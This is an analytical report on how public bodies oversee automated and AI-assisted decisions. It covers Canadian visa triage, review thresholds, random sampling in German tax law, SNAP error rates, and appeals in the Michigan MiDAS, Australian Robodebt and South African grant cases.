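Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses lighter review for routine visitor visa applications. It started with applications from China and India in 2018 and added all other countries in 2022, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). Its software picks out straightforward applications, such as some from people Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, and finds the applicant eligible. An officer then checks for any security or criminal reason to keep the person out and makes the final decision. For every other application, an officer assesses eligibility too.

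IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the department's software makes assessing eligibility in simple cases 87% faster. This figure measures only the speed of that step. To check accuracy, the department sends a share of the applications that the software would have approved to an officer for full review.

Although the software cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal, officers can still draw conclusions when it does not approve one. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants qualify, and the software approves 50 of those 80. Officers then review the remaining 50 applicants, of whom 30 qualify and 20 do not, so the share they should refuse has risen from 20% to 40%. They may read the 30 qualifying applications more sceptically than they would have among the original 100, even though the applications are the same. The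 research on rare targets gives some reason to expect this, because people need less evidence to report something when it is common.

IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this works. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's official impact assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment stresses transparency and safeguards, but applicants could not see how officers reached decisions and tried to work it out from one another's experiences.

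Das and colleagues also describe complaints about Chinook, a separate spreadsheet-based tool that condenses applications for officers. Immigration lawyers say that some refusals use standard wording that seems unconnected to the applicant's evidence. IRCC replies that Chinook does not use AI and does not make or recommend decisions. These accounts raise doubts about how carefully officers read difficult applications, although they cannot show that triage causes wrongful refusals. The case for triage depends on officers using the time they save to read the difficult applications more closely.

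### Automating approvals but not refusals

Canada's system follows a general rule that software may approve applications but only a person may refuse them. The rule is attractive because applicants facing refusal may have an explanation that is not in the data, while those who get what they asked for have little need for a hearing. Staff can then spend most of their time on the people who stand to lose something.

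Wrong approvals can still do harm. An unsafe visitor may hurt someone, which is one reason for Canada to keep an officer's security check on every application. A claimant who receives a benefit by mistake may later have to repay it. The rule works best when a wrong approval does little harm and staff can correct it without leaving the person worse off.

It also assumes that approving one person does not take a place from another. If a support programme has room for 100 families and software fills 80 of the places automatically, the families who apply later compete for the other 20. Even if staff make every refusal themselves, the software has already allocated most of the places.

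Most people on a population register have not applied for anything. The rule that only refusals need human review still makes sense in fraud detection, where leaving someone alone is equivalent to approving them. But if software offers preventive care to the people with the highest scores, it has in effect refused everyone else, and a health service that followed the rule literally would need a person to review all of them.

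### Which number triggers a review?

Any system that refers uncertain cases for human review needs a measure of uncertainty, and the choice of measure can matter more than the threshold. In *Beyond accuracy*, a paper on how public bodies should test AI, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 topics. Yorke compared eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning first. All eight matched the human coders' choices on 68% to 70% of questions.

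In each set-up, Yorke then flagged any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review. The share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. If the invented office's tool varied this much, the same threshold could send its 20 reviewers, who have time for 7,200 cases a month, anywhere from 1,800 to 82,000.

The score was the highest probability that the model gave to any topic code at one chosen point in its output. Flagging answers by this score worked reasonably well in the basic set-up, where it flagged 36% of answers and the rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% overall. When the model had to reason step by step before answering, it flagged only 0.9%, and the rest were 68.7% accurate, compared with 68.5% overall. In that set-up, the chosen point could come before the final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in the answer at all.

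This was one task with one model, no reviewers took part, and topic labels are quite different from risk scores. But any agency could make Yorke's comparison by checking whether predictions are more accurate for the cases that skip review than for cases in general. If they are not, the agency might as well choose cases for review at random.

A threshold that works in testing can also fail in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's mammography software at 12 NHS sites. The live data differed enough from the test data that the thresholds needed resetting. A public body that sets its threshold only at launch may not notice that some harder cases are no longer being reviewed.

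### Can a second AI do the reviewing?

AI can be a good check on people. In PRAIM, the software prompted radiologists to look again at 2,233 scans that they had dismissed but it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of these, and 204 of the women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues also cite the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which one radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and called back 4% fewer women.

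In both studies, the AI checked a person, whose mistakes tend to differ from a machine's. There is less reason to expect one AI to catch another's mistakes. All eight of Yorke's set-ups gave the same answer to 908 questions, and that answer differed from the human coders' label on 191 of them. The basic set-up disagreed with the coders on about 365 questions in total, so just over half of its apparent errors also appeared in all seven others. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, since a question can fit more than one topic.

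Shared errors limit what extra checks can achieve. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and a second AI catches 80% of its errors. If the second AI is equally likely to catch any error, 2% of cases are still wrong after one check and 0.4% after another equally good, independent check. But if half the errors come from faulty records that every AI treats as correct, at least 5% of cases stay wrong however many AIs check them. Yorke's set-ups all used the same model. Models from different companies might share fewer errors, but they would all still miss a diagnosis missing from the patient's record, whereas a GP could ask the patient.

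Naito objects that an AI used to verify another AI must itself be verified, and that a person who approves its results without checking them is certifying something nobody has reviewed. The objection is right about responsibility, but it doesn't rule out using a second AI. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and an agency can test both on cases where it knows the answer. If the second AI finds more errors than a hurried caseworker, using it may well make decisions more accurate.

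A decision that passes from one AI to another is still solely automated in law, even if a caseworker then approves it without considering the case.

A second AI could instead help choose which cases people see. If two models disagree about a case, at least one is wrong, which is a good reason to send it to a person. Yorke's eight set-ups disagreed on 291 questions, or 24% of the total. The basic set-up's answer differed from the human coders' label on about 174 of these, or 60%, compared with 30% of all questions. Reviewers who looked only at the disputed questions would find errors at twice the average rate, but would miss the 191 on which every set-up gave the same apparently wrong answer.

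## Can a sample stand in for reviewing every case?

A random sample can show a public body how often its system is wrong, but most of the people those errors affect will not be in the sample. The estimate is reliable only if reviewers examine the sampled cases thoroughly. Germany allows software to assess some tax returns with no human review, as long as officials fully check a random selection. Auditors have found that officials often gave these random cases no more attention than any others.

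### A thousand people the model did not flag

In the invented office, 2,200 true cases are among the 192,800 people the model does not flag. Suppose the office picks 1,000 of these people at random and spends 20 minutes reviewing each. Reviewers should find about 11 true cases, or 1.1% of the sample. Applying that share to all the unflagged people gives an estimate of about 2,100 missed cases.

The office has no other estimate, and this one depends partly on which cases are sampled. If p is the true share of missed cases and n is the sample size, about 95% of random samples give a share within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Here p is 1.14% and the margin is 0.66 percentage points, so the office's estimate would usually fall between roughly 930 and 3,470 missed cases. Its estimate of recall would usually fall between 34% and 66%, a wide range around the true figure of 45%.

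The sample takes 333 hours, or 14% of the team's month, which reviewers would otherwise spend on flagged cases. If they skip the 1,000 lowest-ranked flagged people, and 15% of those are true cases, they miss 150 true cases to find 11 in the sample. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find true cases, and the office has to justify the time by what it learns.

| Sample | Share of reviewing time | Usual range of the estimate |
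|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 in one month | 14% | 930–3,470 |
| 4,000 in one month | 56% | 1,570–2,830 |
| 250 a month for a year | 3.5% | 1,470–2,930 |
| 1,000 a month for a year | 14% | 1,830–2,570 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews. Small monthly samples add up to a good estimate over a year, but by then the office may have been missing more people for months. The size of the register hardly affects precision, so a sample of 1,000 would estimate the percentage about as precisely for a country of 20 million people as for a smaller population. This makes sampling much more affordable for large public bodies than for small ones.

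### When the sample finds no errors

A clean sample does not prove that a system makes no errors. If a share p of cases is wrong, the chance that n random cases include no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if reviewers find no errors in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For the invented office, a sample of 1,000 with no missed cases could still mean a rate of 0.3%, or about 580 people.

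A random sample may include too few people from a small group to estimate that group's error rate well. Suppose 2% of the people on the register need an interpreter. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and if reviewers found no errors in those 20 cases, the group's error rate could still be as high as about 14%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the office would need to review about 300 cases from the group and find no errors. A random sample of the whole register would need 15,000 people to include that many, but the office could pick 300 directly from the group and review them in 100 hours.

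An analyst who samples one group more heavily must correct for this when calculating the overall error rate. Suppose reviewers find 15 errors among 300 people who need an interpreter and 10 among 1,000 others. The combined sample has an error rate of 1.9%, but people who need an interpreter make up only 2% of the register, so the overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 1.1%.

Comparing error rates between groups takes even more work. The office would need to review about 2,300 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%. That would take nearly two-thirds of a month's work.

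### Helping people outside the sample

Reviewing 1,000 unflagged people corrects about 11 of the 2,200 missed cases and leaves the rest uncorrected. The ICO's draft guidance accepts spot checks only for monitoring a system.

A sample can still help people outside it if the errors in their scores have the same cause as errors found in the sample. Suppose four of the 11 missed people had recently moved, and the software had lost their earlier records. The office could repair the link between the databases and score everyone again. But to correct a doctor's one-off typing mistake, it would have to find that particular patient.

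A small sample could reveal problems like the faulty inputs in Allegheny County's screening tool, which went uncorrected for more than a year. If a fault affects 5% of scores, a random check of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected score. The checker would have to compare the model's inputs with the original records, not just judge whether staff made a sensible decision.

### Random checks in German tax law

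Germany's Fiscal Code makes random review a condition of using software to select tax returns for checking. The rules have applied since January 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. Section 155(4) allows tax offices to issue fully automated assessments. Section 88(5) requires the software to randomly select a sufficient number of returns for officials to review in full. Officials must also check the returns it flags, and must be able to choose any other return for full review. The authorities must regularly test whether the system meets its objectives.

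*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the audit office of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes how a filter screens income tax returns for signs of risk, such as a deduction the taxpayer has never claimed before or a figure very different from last year's. If the filter finds none, the software can issue the assessment without any official knowing what the return contained. If it finds something, an official normally deals only with the flagged points. In randomly selected cases, officials are supposed to look beyond those points.

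Full automation is still fairly uncommon. It covered 12.9% of income tax assessments in 2022 and 16.7% in 2024, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), a German federal government answer to parliament. One obstacle is that new tax laws often require taxpayers to submit documents, which stops software from processing the return alone. The Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, criticised such laws in 2025 and argued that understaffed tax offices can apply the law properly only if most of the process is automated.

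Rhineland-Palatinate cut the share of tax returns it selects at random for review from 3% to 2% from the 2018 tax year, to match the other states. With more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, the state still reviews about 26,000 random returns, enough to estimate an error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Sampling error is therefore small for the state as a whole, and the accuracy of its estimates depends mostly on how well officials do the reviews.

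### What the auditors found

The Rhineland-Palatinate auditors re-examined 488 randomly selected assessments and found defects in the handling of 293, or 60%. The tax offices had charged about €175,000 too little overall. The auditors found no difference in breadth or depth between the officials' reviews of these cases and reviews where officials only had to answer the filter's queries. Officials had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five. They had accepted doubtful claims without simple checks, such as how far the taxpayer lived from work.

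The 60% includes cases where officials had not investigated enough, so it is not the share of tax bills that were wrong. The cases came from a few tax offices, and the state tax authority said officials had handled most of them before it ran training on the subject. But Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz notes that auditors in Bavaria and Berlin reached similar conclusions.

The Bundesrechnungshof had reported the same problem in 2012, before random selection became a legal requirement. In 79% of the random cases it examined, officials had not followed up entries that needed explaining. Some offices had told staff to review the random cases intensively, while others had told them only to check that the return was plausible.

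The federal auditors also used a route planner to check the distances in returns that claimed commuting costs. The filter had not flagged these costs in 76% of the returns. In 52% of those, the distance or the number of working days was clearly too high, and the doubtful deductions averaged €333. An official who only read the return could not have spotted most of the wrong distances, however long they spent on it.

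Weak reviews of random cases also distort later decisions about the filter. Federal and state working groups decide which risks it should look for, relying mainly on results from the random cases. If officials accept faulty returns without checking them properly, the filter seems to miss fewer errors than it does, and nobody has a reason to improve it. The Rhineland-Palatinate auditors also found that, in nearly 40% of the cases they examined, staff had recorded taxpayers' original figures incorrectly.

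The auditors recommended written rules for reviewing randomly selected cases. Officials should check everything regardless of the amount, ask for the necessary documents and record their reasoning, and should not accept a claim just because it seems credible. The auditors also wanted supervisors to sign off on these cases. The state authority agreed to revisit its instructions but rejected the sign-off because it did not fit a new approval system that the federal and state governments were developing.

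ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up by Bavaria's audit office, records that the state's finance ministry considered special quality teams for random cases but rejected them because no evidence from other states showed that they worked. The auditors replied that only one state had such teams, so nobody could expect evidence from several. The ministry later reported that it had instead covered the subject in meetings and training courses, and the auditors accepted that it had largely met their concerns. The follow-up gives no new figure for the quality of the reviews, but Bavaria could get one by having auditors redo a few hundred random cases.

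### Testing reviewers with known errors

The German auditors measured the quality of reviews by redoing them. An office can also measure it by inserting files with known answers into reviewers' normal work. The office needs this information because a sample's result depends on how reliable its reviewers are:

a = pd + (1 − p)f

Here a is the share of people the reviewers mark as true cases, p is the true share, d is the chance that they recognise a true case, and f is the chance that they wrongly mark someone else. Suppose the invented office's reviewers recognise 70% of true cases and wrongly mark 1% of other people. In the sample of 1,000, they would correctly mark about eight people and wrongly mark about ten. The office would conclude that it was missing about 3,450 people when the real number is 2,200. Even a low rate of false alarms has a large effect because true cases make up so little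 of the sample.

If the office knows the share of errors that reviewers catch (d) and the share of correct files they wrongly flag (f), it can estimate the true error rate as p = (a − f)/(d − f), where a is the share of files they flag. To measure d and f, specialists could take closed cases, establish the right answer for each, and change the names and other identifying details. Managers would then mix the files into the normal queue without telling reviewers which they were. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 inserted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 61% and 79%. The office would also need to insert files without errors to measure false alarms. Each 100 inserted files would take about 33 hours to review.

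The office should insert only a few true cases at a time. Adding 100 to its sample of 1,000 unflagged people would raise the share of true cases from about 1% to 10%. Reviewers might then miss true cases less often than usual, as radiologists did in Evans and colleagues' study when cancers were more common.

Managers should also be careful about judging individual reviewers by how many inserted errors they catch. If each of the 20 reviewers gets five inserted errors a month, someone who catches 70% of errors in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of catching all five, and about the same chance of catching two or fewer. The difference between the best and worst reviewers in a single month could easily be luck.

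Inserting files with known errors probably makes reviewers look better than they are. The office can only insert errors that somebody has already found, and these are likely to be easier to spot than the ones nobody has noticed. Reviewers can't phone an invented claimant, so inserted files test how well they read a record but not how well they question people. The office must also remove each inserted file before anyone acts on it.

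Another method is to have two people review the same sample separately. Suppose one finds ten errors and the other finds nine, including seven that the first also found. Together they have found 12. If they miss errors independently, the total is about 10 × 9/7, or 13, so both have probably missed one. The true number will be higher if some errors are hard for everyone to find. This method doubles the work of reviewing the sample, but it uses real cases, and both reviewers can contact the people concerned.

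### When money depends on the sample

The United States has long used samples to check its main food benefit, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). More than 40 million people receive it in a typical month, according to *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026). States run the programme, and quality-control reviewers recheck a random sample of cases to calculate each state's payment error rate. They mostly check staff decisions rather than model predictions, so SNAP is more useful as an example of how agencies respond to a sample than as evidence on reviewing risk scores.

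The rate is a share of benefit dollars, not of households. In Maryland, for example, overpayments were $8.85 of every $100 in benefits and underpayments were another $4.79, according to leppekja's *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, an analysis on a personal website. The newsletter Debt Dispatch reports in *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program’s Broken Incentive Structure* that the national rate for the 2025 financial year was 10.62%, and that overpayments made up more than 87% of this.

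Under a 2025 law, the result will determine how much of its benefit costs a state pays from October 2027. So far, the federal government has always paid the full cost of benefits. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), a state will pay 5% if its error rate is at least 6% but below 8%, and up to 15% if the rate is higher.

Because the error rate comes from a sample, chance can move a state across one of these thresholds. If a state's true rate is exactly 6%, its measured rate will fall below 6% in about half of all years. If it issued $2 billion in benefits, it would owe nothing in those years and at least $100 million in the others, even though its staff's accuracy had not changed. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that states' shares will vary considerably from year to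 year through chance alone. Raising payments gradually with the error rate, or using a three-year average, would reduce this effect.

To lower their error rates, states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for likely mistakes before any money goes out, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). Michigan uses AI to review more cases, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). An official in New York City told reporters that AI finds mismatched calculations before someone processes a case, according to a story carried by ArcaMax. Advocates told Axios that there is little evidence of safeguards (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

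These tools could well prevent mistakes by catching mismatched calculations early. But a state can also lower its error rate by turning away complicated applicants, because the rate covers only households that receive benefits, not families the state wrongly refused. In Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch raised this incentive to deny benefits and asked whether the state's AI makes mistakes with complicated applications or with applicants whose first language is not English.

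The number of people on SNAP fell by 10% between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, notes that commentators have blamed the 2025 reforms, especially the link between costs and error rates. The fall is a good reason to sample refusals as carefully as payments, although it does not show that states are wrongly refusing people.

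Error rates change by chance and with the mix of households, so a lower rate would not prove that the AI worked. States could test the tool by using it on a random half of applications and having quality-control reviewers check cases from both halves. If 20% of cases contain an error without the AI and 15% with it, reviewing about 900 cases in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

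### Proving that oversight works

Green would require evidence of this kind before an agency could use an algorithm in important decisions. Green wants "institutional oversight" to replace the assumption that individual reviewers will catch a tool's mistakes. First, the agency must explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and show that it improves people's decisions and that the proposed human oversight is effective. If the tool violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a person checking each result. Second, the agency must publish this justification, and cannot use the tool until the public has reviewed and approved it.

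Green would require agencies to show that the person overseeing an algorithm makes a difference. Under many current rules, an agency can adopt a tool once it has put a person in the process, and critics then have to show that the person makes no difference. Green does not want to ban algorithms or let them decide alone.

The hypothetical office could run the test before launch, using files with known answers. Some reviewers would see the model's score and others would not, and the office would compare both groups with the model alone. Reviewers would need the same time per case as they would have at work, because a trial that allowed 20 minutes per file would not show how well they perform with five.

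A test before launch can also go out of date as the model changes, staff leave and reviewers get used to the tool. Agencies would need to repeat it, and inserted files and random samples are a practical way to do so.

Public approval may be the harder part of the proposal. The German Fiscal Code forbids publishing details of the tax filter if that could undermine consistent and lawful taxation, since people could learn which claims escape attention. A tax authority could still publish its error rates and test results without revealing the filter's rules. The public might also be too willing to approve a tool that mainly burdens an unpopular group, such as people suspected of benefit fraud.

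A strict standard of proof also has a drawback, because agencies rarely test their existing methods this thoroughly. SNAP's high error rate comes from a process that depends mostly on staff. If an agency waits years for evidence about a tool that would have helped, people will keep living with the old errors. A small randomised trial would be a reasonable compromise, since it produces the evidence while limiting how many people a bad tool can harm.

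### Who should watch the whole system?

Reviewers who check files one at a time can't easily notice that errors have doubled across a register. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone can stop or change a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report. In the systemic layer, people look at results across many cases and may retrain the model or change how staff use it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties, for instance by ordering a hospital to retrain its model.

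A random sample belongs mainly in the systemic layer. German tax offices formally had such a layer, but outside auditors found that it was not working. Such auditors fit best in the compliance layer. Their finding suggests that a public body should have someone outside the sampling team check its sampling too.

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They argue that overseers need to understand when to act and have the power to do so. Their framework, which came from discussions among researchers in several fields, is a way to assign responsibilities. It is not evidence that agencies with three layers make fewer mistakes.

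### When should a bad sample stop the system?

Monitoring can end in a report that nobody acts on. Section 88(5) requires regular checks on the German system but sets no error rate at which automated assessment must stop. In SNAP, a bad result is automatically expensive for a state, which gives states an incentive to improve the number by any means. An agency could instead decide in advance which specific repairs a bad sample result will trigger.

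The invented office first has to choose what counts as a bad result. It expects about 11 missed cases in each monthly sample of 1,000. It wants to know quickly if the number of missed cases on the register doubles, without raising the alarm every time a sample contains more than usual by chance.

| Raise the alarm at | Chance of a false alarm each month | Chance of noticing a doubling in the first month |
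|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 or more | 12% | 94% |
| 20 or more | 1.3% | 75% |
| 24 or more | Under 0.1% | 43% |

Adding a second sample works better than any of these. If the first sample contains 16 or more, the office immediately draws another 1,000 people and raises the alarm only if that sample also contains 16 or more. The chance of a false alarm is then about 1.3%, the same as with a limit of 20, but the chance of noticing a doubling rises to 89%. When nothing is wrong, the office needs the second sample in only about one month in nine.

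Slow changes are harder to notice. If missed cases rose by half, one month's sample would contain 20 or more only about a quarter of the time. The office could also add up the last six samples, which would normally contain about 68 missed cases, and investigate if the total reached 88. Once the increase had lasted six months, this check would detect it about 93% of the time.

After an alarm, the office cannot review everyone's case again, so it should first look for what the missed cases have in common. If most involve people who recently moved, and the register has 4,000 such people, reviewing them all takes 1,333 hours, or just over half the team's hours for the month. If there is no pattern, the office could start with the people whom a missed case would harm most. The date of the last good sample shows roughly how far back to go, although a gradual fault may have begun earlier.

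Halting the system should mean stopping the action that does harm. An office whose software wrongly suspends benefits can stop the suspensions and keep paying people while it investigates. In preventive care, switching off the model would take help away from patients it had correctly identified. A health service might do better to keep contacting those patients and ask GPs to refer others the model may be missing.

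Someone whose targets don't depend on the software running also needs the authority to order the halt. That person will hesitate if a halt would leave thousands of cases with no one to decide them, so before launch the office should plan which decisions staff will take over, which will wait, and who will get the benefit of the doubt while waiting.

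## Can people be left to ask for a review themselves?

Review on request saves a lot of staff time, but it corrects only the mistakes that people notice, understand and manage to contest. For years, automated systems produced false accusations in Michigan and unlawful debts in Australia, even though people could appeal. People in South Africa who are refused a small monthly grant can also appeal, but they almost always lose.

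When people are left to ask for a review themselves, the software's decision takes effect straight away, and staff look at it only if the person affected objects. UK law now relies on this approach for many automated decisions.

Suppose software at a benefits agency stops 10,000 payments a month. Reviewing each case for 20 minutes before stopping the payment would take 28 reviewers working 120 hours a month each. If the agency instead reviews only the cases where people object, and 500 do, just over four reviewers could spend an hour on each case. That is three times as long per case, and the reviewer starts with the person's own explanation.

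### Four steps to a corrected decision

Suppose also that 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are mistakes. Before the agency corrects a mistake, the person affected has to learn of the decision, understand it well enough to see what is wrong, and object in time. The objection then has to reach a reviewer who has the time to investigate and the power to change the result. The rates below are invented.

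| Step | Share who get through | People remaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Payment wrongly stopped | – | 1,000 |
| Learns of the decision | 90% | 900 |
| Understands it | 70% | 630 |
| Objects in time | 60% | 378 |
| Reviewer corrects it | 80% | 302 |

Each percentage applies only to people who got through the previous step, so the overall chance of a correction is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 30%. Although each rate is at least 60%, 698 people are left with a wrong decision. Perfect reviewers would raise the number of corrections only to 378. The agency would do better to help more people object in time, because raising that rate from 60% to 90% would produce 454 corrections. If any rate is close to zero, few decisions will be corrected, however high the other rates are.

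The three real systems below match or flag records automatically, and not all of them make statistical predictions. But people trying to contest a risk score would have to get through the same four steps.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and went through cases from as far back as 2007. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

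Many of the accused had little chance to object. The state auditor found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people. Someone accused over a claim from 2007 might well have since moved house or thrown away the payslips that would have settled the matter.

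The scale of the problem became clear when the state itself reopened some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged as fraud. It found that 93% of the fraud findings it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing another 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had re-examined 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5%, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement had not been a reliable safeguard. It may have prevented some errors, but the cases that staff handled may also have differed from the rest.

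In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks. The average is $600 a week, so she seems to have hidden $600 of earnings in every week she claimed. During the re-review, the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers were often reluctant to provide one. So some of the reversals show only that the agency could not prove fraud.

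The state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 and paid out money in autumn 2022, according to Bridge Michigan. The agency had stopped making these decisions automatically seven years before the payout.

### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar averaging mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Software compared the result with the income they had declared each fortnight while on benefits, as Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* explains. People whose income had varied could seem to owe money even if they had declared everything correctly. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019,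 or roughly A$4,000 each.

The government could raise a debt on the averaged figure alone, without an official first checking when the person had earned the money. It did not announce an end to this until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Joel Townsend, who directs a university law clinic, told the Law Society Journal that the system in effect made benefit recipients responsible for proving whether a debt existed. Some of the supposed overpayments dated from 2010–11, so people could need payslips at least four years old.

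Review on request is meant to let people correct a decision that the agency had good reason to make. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove a figure the agency had no good evidence for, and anyone who had lost their records could end up paying money they did not owe.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found in 2023 that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

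For some people, all four steps worked and they won their appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019, and the government kept using the same method against everyone else.

### A monthly grant in South Africa

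South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to working-age adults with little or no income. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). Software checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts (Wits University, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, 2026). The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) repeats the bank check every month and excludes anyone who received more than the R624 limit.

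The bank check counts money coming in, whatever the reason for it. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed 900 people on low incomes who had missed at least one monthly grant. Those who had failed the bank check described 230 transfers into their accounts. Only 31 were pay for work, while 51 were money received on someone else's behalf. One person's mother sewed clothes for members of her church and sometimes took payment through her child's account.

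Applicants have 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but the regulations do not let them submit new evidence. According to Howson and colleagues, an appeal in practice just reruns the same automated checks. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that a lawyer for the government told the court that applicants can correct their details in the relevant database, and that the tribunal then checks the databases again. That could help someone whose old employment record wrongly shows them as having a job, but not the person with the sewing money, because the bank's record of the deposit is correct.

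Very few appeals succeed. The Citizen's *SRD grant* reports that the authorities approved about 112,000 of roughly 10 million appeals in one financial year, or about 1%. In Howson and colleagues' survey, 84% of applicants had appealed at least once, and only 5.3% had ever won.

The tribunal also receives far more appeals than it could examine carefully. At one point in 2022 it had received 3.6 million and decided about 0.5 million, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. Lawyers for the applicants now put the number of appeals at a million a month, which would take about 2,800 reviewers at 20 minutes per appeal. A SASSA spokesperson says in GroundUp's *R350 grant* that anyone who loses can go to court, but at their own expense. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover R370.

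Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules. In January 2025 the High Court ruled in their favour in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The government had argued that appeals would correct any wrongful exclusions, and conceded that the appeal process should be wider and allow new evidence. Judge Twala struck down the ban on new evidence but did not accept that a wider appeal would be enough, because applicants would still have to wait too long. The judge therefore also declared invalid the automated bank and database checks and the rule that people could apply only online.

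The timing argument is especially strong for this grant because someone who needs January's money for food gets little help from a decision in April. It would be weaker for a tax refund that the person could wait for.

The High Court's ruling is on hold while the government appeals, according to May (2026) in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November, Damons reports.

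### What a success rate leaves out

The invented agency gets 10% of its 10,000 decisions wrong, but someone could infer a much higher or lower rate from the objections. Of the 500 people who objected, 378 had lost their payments by mistake and 122 had not. Reviewers corrected 302 decisions, so 60% of objections succeeded, and a newspaper might report that the agency gets most of its decisions wrong. A manager might reply that reviewers overturned only 3% of all decisions.

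The agency cannot settle the argument from its appeal records, because they would look identical if 4,000 of the decisions were wrong but the same 378 people objected. In that case, 38% of the 9,500 people who did not object would have received a wrong decision, instead of 6.5%. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, the agency would have to review a random sample of their cases.

Real success rates vary enormously:

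| Decisions examined | Share changed |
|---|---:|
| MiDAS fraud findings that the state reopened | 93% |
| Michigan fraud findings with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| New Zealand benefit decisions after a review | 17% |
| South African grant refusals after an appeal | About 1% |

Michigan chose to reopen its cases, while people in New Zealand and South Africa asked for their reviews, so the table doesn't show that South Africa makes the fewest mistakes. The New Zealand figure covers 1,716 cases decided in the year to June 2025, of which a review committee overturned 9% and partly changed 7%, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *The Ministry's internal appeals process* (2025).

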